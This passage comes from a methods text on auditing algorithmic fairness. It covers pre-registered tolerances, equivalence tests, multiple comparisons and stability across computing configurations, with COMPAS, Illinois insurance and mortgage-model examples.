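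The auditor should set the tolerance before seeing the results, because the choice can change the verdict. In Huang and Hooker's analysis of quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers, Garrison charged about 9% more in mostly minority areas than in white areas with comparable risk, with a 90% interval of roughly 8% to 11%. That gap fails a 5% tolerance but would pass the four-fifths ratio, which allows prices up to 25% higher. Huang and Hooker required insurers to meet both limits, and all 34 failed.

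They would also fix the fairness criterion, the group definitions, the sample and the standard error formula beforehand. The formula is easy to overlook, but for these insurers, one common formula gave standard errors between 0.69 and 1.78 times those from another. An auditor who picked the formula afterwards could therefore sometimes decide the verdict.

The report should state how many comparisons the auditor made, including those that showed nothing. If one gap outside tolerance is enough to fail the rule, the auditor must correct for multiple tests. If the rule passes only when every gap passes its own equivalence test, no correction is necessary, because a rule with an excessive gap can pass only if the test of that gap gives the wrong result. However, requiring every gap to pass also means that fair rules pass less often. With four independent comparisons and an 80% chance of passing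 each, a fair rule passes all four only 41% of the time.

Finally, the report should show how the verdict changes under other reasonable choices. The next table shows this for the COMPAS PPV gap, using versions of the data and a cut-off from earlier.

| Version | Gap (points) | 90% interval | Gap compared with 5 points | Significance test at 0.05 | Three-way verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica's published counts | 3.8 | 0.6 to 7.1 | Pass | Not significant | Undecided |
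| File without incomplete cases | 5.5 | 1.9 to 9.0 | Fail | Significant | Undecided |
| Published counts, extra reoffenders removed | 6.0 | 2.3 to 9.7 | Fail | Significant | Undecided |
| File without incomplete cases, high scores only | 2.4 | −3.1 to 7.9 | Pass | Not significant | Undecided |

The two-way verdicts reverse from row to row, while the three-way verdict stays the same. A three-way verdict can still change when an interval ends close to a limit, but it cannot change from "within" to "outside" without a large change in the estimate.

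### A protocol for changes in computing

*Same Model, Different People* sets out a stability protocol for changes in the hardware, software and number format used to run a model. The paper calls each combination of these an execution contract. Before scoring any records, the auditor declares the groups, weights, tests and acceptable contracts. The acceptable contracts include the configuration the company will use and a high-precision reference.

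The auditor then checks that each machine is using the declared settings, and scores the records at least twice under every contract. The range from the lowest to the highest value of a metric across these runs is its stability interval. A verdict is "numerically robust" if it is the same in every run, and "contract-dependent" otherwise. Separately, the auditor records whether the ordinary sampling interval contains the cut-off. If the verdict is contract-dependent, the auditor must either audit the configuration in use or narrow the list, and report which of the two they did.

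The equalised odds gap by sex in the smaller language model's mortgage decisions ranged from 4.9 to 6.8 points, so the verdict at a 5-point tolerance was contract-dependent. Distinguishing this dependence from sampling uncertainty is useful because collecting more records would not resolve the dependence.

Based on the paper's figures, scoring 20,000 records in 32-bit arithmetic would cost less than $1 in computing time for the smaller language model and about $8 for the larger one. But an outside auditor cannot currently check the settings of a model that a company runs on its own servers, and the study's own records omit some details that the protocol requires.

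Under the protocol, the auditor chooses the contracts, because a company could otherwise list only the ones under which its model passes. It makes sense for the auditor to choose the retraining runs, group definitions and survey weights too. A stability interval covers only the listed alternatives, and unlike a confidence interval, it has no stated probability of containing the population value.

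### Errors that remain

The Illinois insurance audit has narrow intervals, but all its quotes are for one hypothetical driver, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents. The audit measures race by neighbourhood and risk by a state average, and the insurance industry disputed using that average in place of each company's own estimates. Adding postcodes would narrow the intervals but would not show what other drivers pay or whether a better measure of risk would explain part of the gap.

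An unfair rule can pass an equivalence test if the outcome records are biased. Suppose 50% of flagged people in one group and 67% in another actually reoffend, and police catch 80% of the reoffenders in the first group but only 60% in the second. The PPV calculated from the records is then 40% in both groups. With enough records, the 90% interval for the gap would fit inside any tolerance, although the true gap is 17 points. To find the error, the auditor would need evidence from outside the arrest records, such as a survey in which people report their own offences.
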